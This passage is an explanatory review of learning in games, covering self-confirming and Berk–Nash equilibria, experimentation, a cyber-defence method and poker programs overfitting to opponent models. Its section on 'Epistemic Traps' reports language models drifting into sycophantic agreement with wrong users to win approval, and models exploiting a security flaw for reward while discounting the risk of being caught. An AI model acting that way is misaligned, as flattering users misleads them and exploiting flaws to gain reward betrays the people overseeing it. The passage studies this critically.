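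Every believed slope in this example leads to a different equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Wellman and Hu prove the same for their market with one strategic learner. Once trading settles, the learner keeps seeing the same quantity at the same price, and a line of any slope can pass through that single point. They call the result a self-fulfilling bias. The initial belief affects what the learner trades, its trades affect the prices, and the prices then agree with the belief.

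A perfect model would remove the harm. If the learner knows exactly what price would follow from each amount it might trade, it can still trade the amount it would have traded by taking prices as given, and it will choose a different amount only if the result is better. This assumes that the other agents keep responding to prices in the same way.

The mechanism can occur outside these markets, because it requires only that the learner's data stop varying before they determine its model. It also makes accurate predictions weak evidence for a model when the agent has used that model to choose what to observe.

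### Two players who never coordinate

In the cases so far, the agent does not see the evidence that would correct its beliefs. In an example by Fudenberg and David Kreps, reproduced in Fudenberg and Levine's review, two players see everything. Each chooses A or B, and both get 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, best-responding to a count of the other's past actions, and both start with imaginary counts of 1 for A and √2, about 1.41, for B.

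| Round | Counts for A and B | Expected payoff of best reply | What both play | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1.41 | 0.59 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 1.41 | 0.59 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 2.41 | 0.55 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 2.41 | 0.55 | B | 0 |

In round 1 each player thinks the other will probably play B, so both play A. That puts A ahead in the counts, so both switch to B, and the pattern repeats for ever. The observed frequencies approach 50–50, the same as in a Nash equilibrium where each player chooses at random. Players who randomised independently would differ half the time and earn 0.5 a round on average. These two earn 0 in every round, yet each always expects a little more than 0.5 from the next one.

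The counts are accurate, but each player assumes that the other draws each move at random from a fixed distribution. A model of this kind cannot represent a opponent whose move always matches the player's own. If the moves were independent and 50–50, 20 matches in a row would have a probability of about one in a million. The players miss this evidence because they record only how often the other plays A and B.

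Esponda and Pouzo make the same distinction between the two kinds of error. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's model may include the truth, and the player may lack only the data to identify it. If the model is misspecified, a false hypothesis may be the best fit even for the data the player does see. Berk–Nash equilibrium is a separate concept that covers stable states in which each player best-responds to the best-fitting hypothesis in a misspecified model.

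People probably would not behave like this for long. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) describe a similar case with unequal payoffs, in which the frequencies approach two thirds and one third. They argue that players would notice such a striking pattern. They also point out that when each player has two actions, the perfect correlation disappears for almost any other choice of payoffs. They suspect that larger games contain examples that survive changes in the payoffs, but had not proved it.

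Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, find that players who count the whole history almost surely coordinate in games where both get zero if they fail to. But chance affects fictitious play only when a player has to break a tie at random. With initial counts of 1 and √2 there is never a tie, so the pattern continues. The example is therefore correct, but even a little randomness would end the pattern.

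### Trying other actions

Economists call it experimentation when a player chooses an action that does not look best in order to test the beliefs behind that judgement. In the coordination game, one accidental deviation is enough to make the players coordinate. Suppose player 1 plays B in the first round while player 2 plays A as before. Player 1 has then seen another A and player 2 another B, so in round 2 they play B and A again. Each gets 1, and every further round strengthens both choices. If each player deviated independently in 1% of rounds, it would take about 50 rounds on average until exactly one of them did. Continuing to deviate at that rate afterwards would reduce each player's payoff by about 2%.

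*On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) shows more generally that players eventually coordinate with probability one if they gradually forget old observations and also make small random deviations. Forgetting alone is not enough, since Sela and Herreiner show that players with limited memory may fail to coordinate with others of the same type.

The seller who believes the slope is 10 could also discover its error by selling two units once. It would see a price of 10 instead of the 1 it predicted, and its profit in that round would be 18 instead of the usual 10.5. It does not try because its model predicts that its profit would fall.

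To test the dictator's policy by planting once, the peasant risks the one unit that eating the seed would have provided. Suppose the peasant has *n* seasons left and one harvest would reveal the policy for all of them. Planting then has the higher total expected payoff if the peasant gives the low tax a probability above 1/(2*n* + 1). With one season left the threshold is one third, but with ten it is below 5%. A patient agent should therefore test beliefs that an impatient one would leave untested. Fudenberg and Levine similarly conclude that self-confirming errors can persist indefinitely when players are impatient, and then cause larger losses than errors like the econometrician's. When players are patient, errors like the econometrician's can cause larger losses.

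Even a rational and fairly patient agent may stop testing too early. Levine and Fudenberg compare this to the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who has bad luck on the better machine may sensibly abandon it and never discover the mistake. An agent that thinks its environment is stable sees less and less value in further tests as its data accumulate.

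Reinforcement learners can get stuck in a similar way without explicit beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine's review describes a rule by Börgers and Sarin that adjusts by a constant fraction after each result. Even in an unchanging environment, this rule may end up making the wrong choice in every round. Laslier and colleagues studied another rule, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to the total payoff that action has earned so far. This rule never stops trying every action, and in an unchanging environment it finds the best one.

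How often agents need to experiment depends on which part of the game the false belief concerns. The review cites a proof that outcomes other than Nash equilibria cannot persist if players try every action infinitely often at every decision they reach. Experimenting with probability 1/*t* in round *t* is enough, because the average number of experiments is about 7.5 in the first 1,000 rounds and grows without limit. But suppose a second player moves only when the first one experiments, and also experiments with probability 1/*t*. Both then experiment in the same round with probability 1/*t*², which happens on average only about 1.6 times in an endless game. Fudenberg and Levine note that false beliefs about play two or more steps off the usual path can survive even among very patient players.

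Some experiments also require cooperation. In the investment example, a country that dropped monopolies on its own would lose its investor, which would seem to confirm the agency's belief. To test that belief, both countries would have to drop monopolies together.

Experimenting against an adversary is also risky because it takes the agent away from its safe strategy and because the opponent may choose its response in order to mislead. The risk of leaving the safe strategy is easy to limit in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays uniformly at random but plays paper as a test in a random 1% of rounds can lose at most 0.01 a round on average, even to an opponent who knows the plan. In a game where one branch contains a very large loss, the agent could lose more from a single test than it would ever gain from the information.

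The second risk is harder to limit, because a test is useful only if the opponent will later respond as it did during the test. Suppose that the peasant has ten portions of seed each season, each portion planted yields four units, and the dictator can take the whole harvest without any threat of revolt. The peasant plants one portion and eats nine. The dictator takes only one unit, so the peasant ends the season with 12 instead of the usual 10 from eating all the seed. The next season, the peasant plants all ten portions and the dictator takes all 40 units. Over two seasons the peasant gets 12 instead of 20. The peasant's observation in the first season was accurate, but the dictator had chosen the low tax because of what the peasant would infer from it.

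Theories of self-confirming equilibrium usually assume that players do not try to influence each other's future play. Fudenberg and Kreps justify a similar assumption by imagining thousands of players who meet at random and rarely face the same opponent twice. The assumption can fail when the same two players meet repeatedly. In another of their examples, a patient player faces an opponent that learns by fictitious play, and keeps choosing an action that gives it a lower payoff in every round. The learner eventually adapts, and the patient player's payoff rises to 3 a round instead of 2. The learner's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2, so such steering is not always harmful. But an agent that experiments cannot tell from the responses alone whether its opponent is steering it towards a better outcome or a worse one. A test is more reliable if the opponent cannot distinguish it from ordinary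 play and the stakes are as high as they will be later, but then a bad result does as much harm as the mistake the test was meant to prevent.

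## Equilibria when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Trying other actions corrects a wrong belief only if the agent's model allows for what it then observes. A peasant who plants once and pays the low tax can correct their belief, because they already considered a low tax possible. An agent with a misspecified model can also revise its belief, but only to another false hypothesis.

### One estimate for two situations

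Suppose a learner repeatedly decides whether to attack. The stake is 3 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, and the learner knows the stake before it decides. An attack earns the stake if the opponent does not defend, and loses 0.8 times the stake otherwise. Holding back earns 0. The opponent defends 90% of the time when the stake is 3 and 10% of the time when it is 1. The learner sees after every round whether the opponent defended, but it keeps a single count across both stakes, so it estimates a defence rate of 50%.

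| Stake | Real defence rate | Learner's estimate | Expected payoff from attacking | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −1.86 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.82 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.52 |

At a defence rate of 50%, an attack should earn 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per unit of stake. The learner therefore always attacks, expecting to earn 0.2 a round, but loses 0.52. If it kept a separate count for each stake, it would attack only when the stake is 1 and earn 0.41.

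More data will not help, because 50% is the correct overall average. The learner could detect the problem by checking its score. After 100 rounds, its model predicts an average score of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and the real average will probably be far below that. But a learner that only compares defence rates with one another never makes this check.

### The best-fitting wrong hypothesis

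Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If *t*(*j*) is the real probability of outcome *j* and *m*(*j*) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

KL(*t* ‖ *m*) = Σ *t*(*j*) ln(*t*(*j*)/*m*(*j*)).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is the average of that logarithm, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. It is zero for a perfect fit, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen.

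In an example adapted from Esponda and Pouzo, an opponent folds half the time, but the agent considers only four folding rates.

| Hypothesis | Divergence from the true rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.144 |
| 30% | 0.087 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.511 |

On average, each observation adds the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences to the logarithm of the odds between them. Here that difference is 0.067, so after 100 hands the odds typically favour 60% by about 800 to 1, and the agent becomes practically certain that the opponent folds 60% of the time. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate in this way on the best-fitting hypotheses even when every hypothesis is wrong.

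If two hypotheses fit equally well, beliefs may never settle. Suppose the agent considers only folding rates of 25% and 75%. Every fold multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and every call divides them by three. After 100 hands the numbers of folds and calls typically differ by about ten, so the odds favour one hypothesis by 59,000 to 1. Later data will reverse those odds, and the agent will swing for ever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

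In the attack example, a pooled rate of 50% gives the lowest average divergence over the two stakes, but at 0.37 the fit is still poor. If the learner had initially thought separate rates of 90% and 10% as likely as the pooled rate, it would typically have judged them more than 1,000 times as likely after about 20 rounds.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Berk assumed that the data arrive regardless of what the observer does. In a game, the agent's actions affect what it sees, and so which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to this case. Let *σ* be the strategies that all the players follow, and let *σᵢ*(*a*) be the probability that player *i* takes action *a*. For each hypothesis *θ*, they compute

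*K*(*σ*, *θ*) = Σ *σᵢ*(*a*) KL(*Q*(· | *a*) ‖ *Q_θ*(· | *a*)),

where *Q*(· | *a*) gives the real probabilities of what player *i* observes after action *a*, and *Q_θ*(· | *a*) gives the probabilities under the hypothesis. If players have private information, the sum also runs over what they may know.

The strategies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response given some belief that puts weight only on the hypotheses *θ* that minimise *K*(*σ*, *θ*). In a Nash equilibrium, the belief must also be correct.

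The attack example becomes an equilibrium of this kind if the opponent also has a payoff to optimise. Suppose the opponent gains whatever the learner loses, and loses 3 each time it defends. If the learner always attacks, defending changes the opponent's payoff from -3 to -0.6 when the stake is 3, and from -1 to -2.2 when the stake is 1. The opponent's best response is therefore to defend every time at the high stake and never at the low one. The learner's pooled estimate of how often the opponent defends is still 50%, so it keeps attacking. Neither player sees a reason to change, even though the learner expects to gain 0.2 a round and actually loses 0.7 on average.

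*K* weights each action by how often the player takes it, so actions the player never takes do not constrain its beliefs. The definition therefore also covers players who are wrong only because they lack data. If the hypotheses include the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also identify the outcome of every action, it is a Nash equilibrium.

Every finite game has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. The main theorem is that if Bayesian players repeat a game, maximise their payoff in the current round and believe that their environment is stable, then any behaviour they converge to is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The converse does not hold, because some equilibria may be unreachable from any reasonable starting belief. The proof of the theorem adds small random changes to the payoffs so that behaviour varies smoothly with beliefs.

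### Wrong models of other players

In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo use a simpler definition for games. It assumes that each player knows how often the others choose each action and can be wrong only about the outcomes that follow, so no player can have a wrong model of their opponents. Esponda and Pouzo justify the assumption by supposing that players see each other's actions and count them, but they note that this introduces another misspecification, because players who count actions treat the others' strategies as fixed.

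The 2016 definition is more general. A hypothesis can be any rule that predicts what a player will observe from its own action and information, including a theory of how the others play. This makes two older ideas special cases. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, which Jehiel and Koessler studied, a player sorts situations into classes and expects the others to behave in each situation as they do on average across its class. The learner with one defence rate puts both stakes in the same class. In a fully cursed equilibrium, due to Eyster and Rabin, a player uses all its own information but ignores that the others' actions may depend on what only they know.

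Fully cursed players make a well-known mistake in trade. Suppose a seller is equally likely to value an object at any amount from 0 to 100, and the object is always worth 40 more to the buyer. The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts any price at or above the seller's valuation, so a low price attracts only the less valuable objects. The buyers below know how likely the seller is to accept each price, but two of them ignore the link between acceptance and value.

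| Buyer | Price offered | Expected profit | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the link | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Ignores it, learns every object's value | 45 | 20.25 | 7.88 |
| Ignores it, learns the value only after buying | 26.67 | 7.11 | 7.11 |

The second buyer is fully cursed. It knows that objects are worth 90 to it on average, and expects that average at any price. The third buyer sees only the objects it buys, which are worth 53.33 on average. It does not realise that a higher price would bring better ones, so it offers too little. The third buyer's forecast is exactly right, but it earns the least of the three, slightly less than the second buyer, which has more data and a much worse forecast.

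### When behaviour settles

An equilibrium matters more if learners reach it and stay there. In work that Esponda and Pouzo summarise, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack give an exact condition for this when a single agent has finitely many actions and outcomes. They call an equilibrium action uniformly strict if it is the only best choice under every belief that fits the resulting data as well as possible. An agent that starts with beliefs close enough to the best-fitting ones will very probably settle on such an action for good, but this is not assured if the action isn't uniformly strict.

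Always attacking passes this test against the original, fixed opponent, because the only best-fitting rate is 50% and attacking looks profitable at any rate below about 56%. The peasant who eats all the seed corn fails it, because an optimistic belief fits the data just as well and would lead the peasant to plant. The attacker will go wrong from almost any starting belief, while the peasant has to start with a pessimistic one.

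Some agents believe that their own actions do not affect the outcomes they observe. An agent that models its opponents with a table of frequencies makes this assumption. From any initial belief that rules out none of their hypotheses, such agents have some chance of ending up at each uniformly strict equilibrium.

Behaviour may also never settle. In an example that goes back to Nyarko (1991), a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist thinks sales are *α* − *β* × price, with *α* between 33 and 40 and *β* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are *α* = 42 and *β* = 4, both outside these ranges.

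If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is *α* = 40 and *β* = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, compared with revenue of 68 at the low price. The monopolist switches to a price of 10 but sells only 2 units. Every line that fits this result predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, compared with 20 at the high one, so the monopolist eventually switches back. The price never converges, but the share of rounds at the high price converges to 1/36. At that share, the best-fitting line predicts revenue of about 67 at either price.

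The monopolist keeps trying both prices, and its errors remain. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack found that patience does not always help, because a forward-looking agent may keep seeing value in further experiments and never settle where a short-sighted agent would.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in belief

Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved that a nearly correct model does not always lead to nearly correct beliefs. The following numbers fit an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from that work. An agent wants to know whether its ability is low (0.2) or high (0.6). Each round it chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1, and succeeds with probability *a* × ability + 0.30, but it thinks the constant is 0.29. Effort lowers the agent's payoff and is only worthwhile as a way to learn, so the agent makes less effort as it becomes more certain.

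Suppose the agent's ability is actually low and its effort has fallen to 0.02. It succeeds 30.4% of the time. The correct hypothesis, low ability, predicts 29.4% because of the wrong constant, while high ability predicts 30.2%, so the false hypothesis fits better. At this effort, about 30,000 observations would typically favour it by 1,000 to 1. Once the agent is nearly sure that its ability is high, it again makes almost no effort, so the evidence keeps favouring the false hypothesis. With more than two levels of ability, beliefs converge to the highest level whatever the true level, even if the error in the constant is vanishingly small.

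This is consistent with the 2*Rd* bound, which implies that an agent loses little by acting on a model close to the truth against an opponent who does not react. In that bound, *d* is the largest error, over every action the agent might consider, of the hypothesis it ends up with. Low ability combined with the wrong constant is never off by more than 0.01, so an agent acting on it would lose at most 2% of the payoff range *R*. The agent instead ends up believing in high ability, which is off by 0.39 at full effort. When the misspecification is small, some hypothesis is close to the truth, but the agent may still reject it because it compares hypotheses only on the data that its own behaviour produces.

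This cannot happen if the agent sees the same kind of data whatever it does. Pinsker's inequality bounds *d* by the square root of half the divergence. For the opponent who folds half the time, the 60% hypothesis has a divergence of 0.0204, so *d* is at most 0.101, and its actual value is 0.1. As the divergence of the best available hypothesis goes to zero, so does the possible loss against a fixed opponent.

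Murooka and Yamamoto studied two players who learn about a shared project and see its output but not each other's effort. Each player instead calculates what the other would do, using fixed and slightly wrong beliefs about one feature of the project. Under some technical assumptions, the probability that the players' beliefs stay close to the truth is zero, however small the misspecification. The bound does not apply here even in principle, because both players keep adjusting to what they have learned.

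### When a wrong model pays

Against an opponent who does not react, an agent with a wrong model can earn as much as one with the correct model, but not more, because the correct model leads to the best response. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays a progressive income tax but thinks that tax rises linearly with income. If random variation in income follows a normal distribution, the worker learns the correct average marginal rate at the chosen level of effort, and so works the right amount. A worker who thinks that tax is a fixed share of income mistakes the average rate for the marginal one, and works too much.

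When the opponent does react, an agent can earn more with a wrong model than with the correct one. Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total sales. If both understand this, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks that each extra unit it sells lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, and adjusts the rest of its model until the predicted price is right. It sells 6 units. The other firm's best response is to sell 3, the price falls to 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18.

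| Firm's model | Profit against a firm with the correct model | Profit against a mistaken firm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 9 |
| Thinks it has half its real effect on the price | 18 | 11.52 |

The mistake works like a commitment to sell a lot whatever the rival does, so the rival does best to sell less. Against either kind of rival, a firm earns more with the mistaken model than with the correct one. In economists' terms, the mistaken model is evolutionarily stable against the correct one. If firms copied whichever model was more profitable, they would all end up using the mistaken one, and each would earn 11.52 instead of 16.

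Ba and Gindin found that wrong beliefs can sometimes help everyone. They study two colleagues who overrate their own ability and learn about their environment from joint results. According to Esponda and Pouzo, slight overconfidence can lead both to work harder, and each gains from the other's extra effort. But in the version Esponda and Pouzo work through, overconfident players blame disappointing results on a low return to effort, so each works less than it should for any given effort by the other.

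These cases weaken the argument that experience will eliminate bad models. Most of the theory takes the players' models as given. Researchers have more recently begun to study which misspecifications survive when agents can change their models, and Esponda and Pouzo refer readers to a 2025 review by Bohren and Hauser.

### Cyber defence with adaptive conjectures

The malware NotPetya, which spread in 2017, was designed for destruction, but security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware. Many organisations therefore treated it as extortion, which delayed an effective response. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, use this case to motivate a defence system designed on the assumption that its own model is wrong.

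They treat an intrusion as a zero-sum game. The attacker tries to compromise servers, and the defender decides at each step whether to recover them, which interrupts service to legitimate users. The defender sees security alerts but not the attacker. Their method, conjectural online learning, repeats a short cycle:

1. The defender updates its probabilities for different conjectures about the network and about how far ahead the attacker plans.
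2. It draws one conjecture at random according to these probabilities, and works out what the attacker would do if it were true.
3. It plans a few steps ahead as if the conjecture were certain, and acts.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures concentrate on the best-fitting ones if the network's parameters stop changing. If play also converges, it converges to a variant of Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they give an example in which play does not converge.

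In one simulation, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates up to 80%. Its beliefs settled on the best-fitting conjectures, as the theorem predicts. In simulations where the conjectures included the truth, the defender's costs rose with the error in the conjecture it was using. The method was also much more stable than using reinforcement learning to have attacker and defender repeatedly best-respond to each other, which led to cycles.

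The most realistic test used a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers and compared the method with Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system. Snort can block traffic for high-priority alerts only, or for medium-priority alerts as well. The new method blocked about as few legitimate users as Snort did with the high-priority setting, and about as much of the attacker's traffic as Snort did with the broader setting. It also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through.

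But the defender in this test had only two conjectures about the alerts, and they were the two patterns that occurred. The attacker attacked at every step. The comparison therefore shows that the method can switch quickly between known possibilities, but not how it would perform against an attacker that adapts or does something outside the defender's hypotheses. The theory does not settle this either. The guarantee that planning ahead lowers the defender's costs applies only to the costs predicted by the conjecture, and the bound on how far those costs are from optimal assumes that the conjecture predicts the next few steps correctly.

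### Language models and "Epistemic Traps"

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to failures of language models. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent can agree with a false statement or correct it, and users approve with probability *p_S* if it agrees and *p_H* if it corrects them. The agent believes that these two probabilities always add up to one. If agreeing wins approval with probability *θ*, it thinks correcting must win approval with probability 1 − *θ*. When the agent agrees in a share *π* of cases, the best-fitting value is

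*θ* = *π p_S* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p_H*),

and the agent prefers to agree whenever *θ* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees estimates *θ* at 0.6, concludes that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and continues to agree. Occasional corrections do not change this. If the agent corrects users 10% of the time, they approve of 90% of those corrections, but the best fit to all its data is still *θ* = 0.55. It would have to correct users more than 20% of the time before its model predicted more approval for correcting than for agreeing. An agent that starts by always correcting estimates *θ* at 0.1 and keeps correcting.

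An agent with an accurate model would be honest whenever *p_H* is higher than *p_S*. With this inaccurate model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour if *p_H* is above one half and *p_S* is below it. If both are below one half, the agent keeps switching, because whichever action it has been taking looks worse than the other.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each run, a model chose 50 times between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and could see its ten most recent choices and scores. They varied the approval rates for the two choices over a grid of 100 combinations. The models almost always corrected the user when only corrections earned frequent approval, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. Results varied widely when both earned frequent approval, and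 the models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when neither did.

The pattern matches the theory, but other mechanisms would produce a similar one. An agent that tends to repeat what has just worked and to change after a failure will stick with its first choice when both choices usually succeed, and switch often when both usually fail. An agent with an accurate model but only ten observations to learn from might do the same. Xu and colleagues say the experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. The results are evidence against a fully informed agent that always picks the better option, but they do not establish that the models believe the two approval rates add up to one.

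In a second experiment, a model could report a security flaw for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points at the risk of losing 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Some models were told that the risk was under 10% and that they rarely updated this belief. They continued to exploit the flaw almost every time, even as the real risk rose to 100%. Models told that the risk was above 90% almost never exploited it, even when the real risk was zero.

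Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should limit what an agent can believe, so that unsafe behaviour never looks worthwhile to it. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the instructions included the limits on belief. It shows that these models follow a stated belief against the evidence, at least over 50 rounds. It does not show that ordinary training creates such limits or could impose them reliably. Both experiments also fixed the odds in advance, whereas a real adversary who knew that an agent could not believe the risk was above 10% could set the odds to exploit that limit.

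## Overfitting to a model of the opponent or of the game

It is usually hard to measure how much worse a strategy does against the real opponent than against the model. Poker is an exception because researchers can have a program play millions of hands against a model of an opponent, and then against the opponent itself. In some versions of poker, they can also calculate how much the program would lose to someone who played perfectly against it.

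In machine learning, a system overfits when it keeps improving on its training material but gets worse on new cases. Poker programs have overfitted to models of their opponents and to simplified versions of poker.

### Measuring play in poker

Most of this research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear during the hand. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the other player's bet, or raise. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, whereas in no-limit hold'em players can bet as many of their chips as they like.

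Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a bet per hand. The bet is the larger of two forced payments that open each hand, and players take turns making it. Someone who always folds loses an average of 750, because they alternate between losing a full bet and half a bet. A strong player might aim to win 50. Luck has such a large effect that it can take over a million hands to confirm a difference of 10.

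### Best responses to observed play

Johanson and colleagues modelled seven limit hold'em programs by counting their past actions, and computed a best response to each model, which they call a frequentist best response. To collect the counts, they had each program play an opponent that called and raised at random, because this led the program into a wide range of situations. They then tested every response against all seven programs and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy. The table shows four of the seven.

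| Program modelled | CFR5's winnings from it | Best response's winnings from it | Best response's average against the other seven opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 |

Every best response beat the program it targeted. Some won by more than expected, including the response to PsOpti4, which broke the previous record of 75 against that program. But the responses lost 42 of their 49 matches against the other opponents. CFR5 did not lose to any program and averaged 56 over the same eight opponents, counting its match against itself as a tie.

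A60, a failed attempt at an exploitive program, loses almost three times as much to its best response as a player who always folds would. Yet it beat all six of the best responses that targeted other programs. A very exploitable program can therefore still beat opponents optimised against a different program.

Most of these matches are a harsh test, because the agent has a model of one program and plays a quite different one. S1239 and S1399 allow a milder test, because their designers used the same method and simplified game for both and only ran the calculation longer for one. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106. Even this small change in the opponent reduced the agent's winnings by about 30%.

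### Restricted Nash responses

An agent can protect itself by limiting how much it can lose. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. McCracken and Bowling proposed in 2004 that an agent choose the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent. At the time, this was practical only for rock-paper-scissors.

Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute such strategies in much larger games. The agent imagines that with probability *p* its opponent has to follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise can play however it likes, but the agent does not know which is the case. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that starts with a random draw only the opponent sees. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best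 response to the model when *p* is 1.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens at intermediate values of *p*. Suppose the model again predicts 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. As long as *p* is below 5/6, the free opponent can play enough paper and scissors to make the moves uniform overall, so the agent plays uniformly too. If *p* is between 5/6 and about 0.95, the free opponent cannot fully offset the extra rock, and the agent plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. At higher values of *p*, the agent plays paper every round.

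| Strategy | Payoff per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant paper with probability 1/3, otherwise uniform play | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Restricted Nash response with *p* = 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The second row is the obvious compromise, in which the agent chooses at random, with set probabilities, between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. The restricted Nash response earns twice as much for the same risk because it adds only rock, which beats scissors.

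Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the model. Let *s* be the restricted Nash response, ε its exploitability, *m* the model and *v* the value of the game. The free opponent holds *s* to *v* − ε, so in the modified game *s* earns

*p* *u*(*s*, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − ε).

Any other ε-safe strategy *s*′ earns at least *p* *u*(*s*′, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − ε) against the same opponent. But *s* is a best response to that opponent, so *s*′ cannot earn more than *s*. Since the last terms are equal, *u*(*s*′, *m*) cannot be higher than *u*(*s*, *m*).

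In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 in their simplified version of the game. The response to A60 won 582 from A60, which was about a quarter of what the best response had won but six times what CFR5 won. It won an average of 7 against the other seven opponents, whereas the best response had lost an average of 472. The response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, 6 less than the response to S1239 won.

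Even with this protection, the restricted Nash response did worse than CFR5 against those other seven opponents, where CFR5 averaged 51. A response to A60 is therefore worth using only if the agent meets A60 often enough. If the other opponents are all equally likely, the restricted Nash response does better than CFR5 when at least one opponent in twelve is A60, and the best response does better than CFR5 when at least one in five is.

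Johanson and colleagues also tested two adaptive programs against opponents they had never faced. Both programs chose among four counter-strategies according to how well each was scoring, but one used best responses and the other used restricted Nash responses. In 1,000-hand matches against two outside competition programs, the program with restricted Nash responses won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did, while the program with best responses did poorly. The restricted Nash responses seem to exploit weaknesses that many programs share.

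### When the model comes from limited data

The proof guarantees the best trade-off against the model, which may differ from the real opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, measured the difference using a program similar to Orange, an aggressive player from an earlier match against human professionals. Orange's designers had computed its strategy as if the winner of each hand received 7% more than usual. The version in the experiment was hard to exploit, since no strategy for the same simplified game could win more than 28 from it.

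When the model of the opponent program was built from a million games, raising *p* made the restricted Nash response win more from the model, but the response began to do markedly worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising *p* made the response more exploitable and also made it win less from the program. The agent would have done better to ignore the data and play an equilibrium strategy.

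The source of the games also mattered. The million games came from matches against Probe, a simple program that never folds. When Johanson and Bowling instead used a million games of the opponent playing against itself, the model was useless. A program that plays itself never reaches the situations it avoids, and the model predicted that the opponent would always call in those situations.

This assumption is especially harmful because a player who always calls is easy to beat. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues calculated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011) that such a player can lose 1.163 big blinds a hand in limit hold'em. The gaps in the model therefore look very profitable, and a response optimised against the model will tend to steer the game towards them. This is extremal Goodhart, and it explains why data from the opponent's normal play can be a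 poor basis for exploiting it.

### Data biased responses

Johanson and Bowling's remedy is to vary *p* from one situation to another. In their data biased response, the imaginary opponent has to follow the model with a probability that depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation. One version uses

*P* = *P*_max × *n*/(*s* + *n*),

where *P*_max is the highest confidence the agent allows itself and *s* controls how quickly confidence grows. If the agent has never seen a situation, *P* is zero and the imaginary opponent can do its worst there. The agent no longer needs to guess that the opponent would call.

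Of the four rules tested, the simplest assigned full confidence to the model after a single observation, and it still overfitted. Removing the guesses was not enough, because frequencies from a handful of observations are also unreliable. The other three rules required more observations or increased confidence gradually, and none overfitted, even with *P*_max set to 1.

With only 100 or 1,000 games, a gradual rule gained very little from the opponent, but it also became only slightly more exploitable as long as *P*_max was below 1. It could also use the self-play data, but the games against Probe gave better results.

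The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the agent adds *s* imaginary observations to its data in each situation and an adversary chooses them. In rock-paper-scissors, adding 100 evenly divided imaginary rounds to 40 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors still left constant paper as the best response. If an adversary chooses those 100 rounds instead, then with *P*_max at 1, *P* is 100/200, or 0.5, and the agent plays uniformly. It would try to exploit the extra rock only after more than 500 real rounds in the same proportions.

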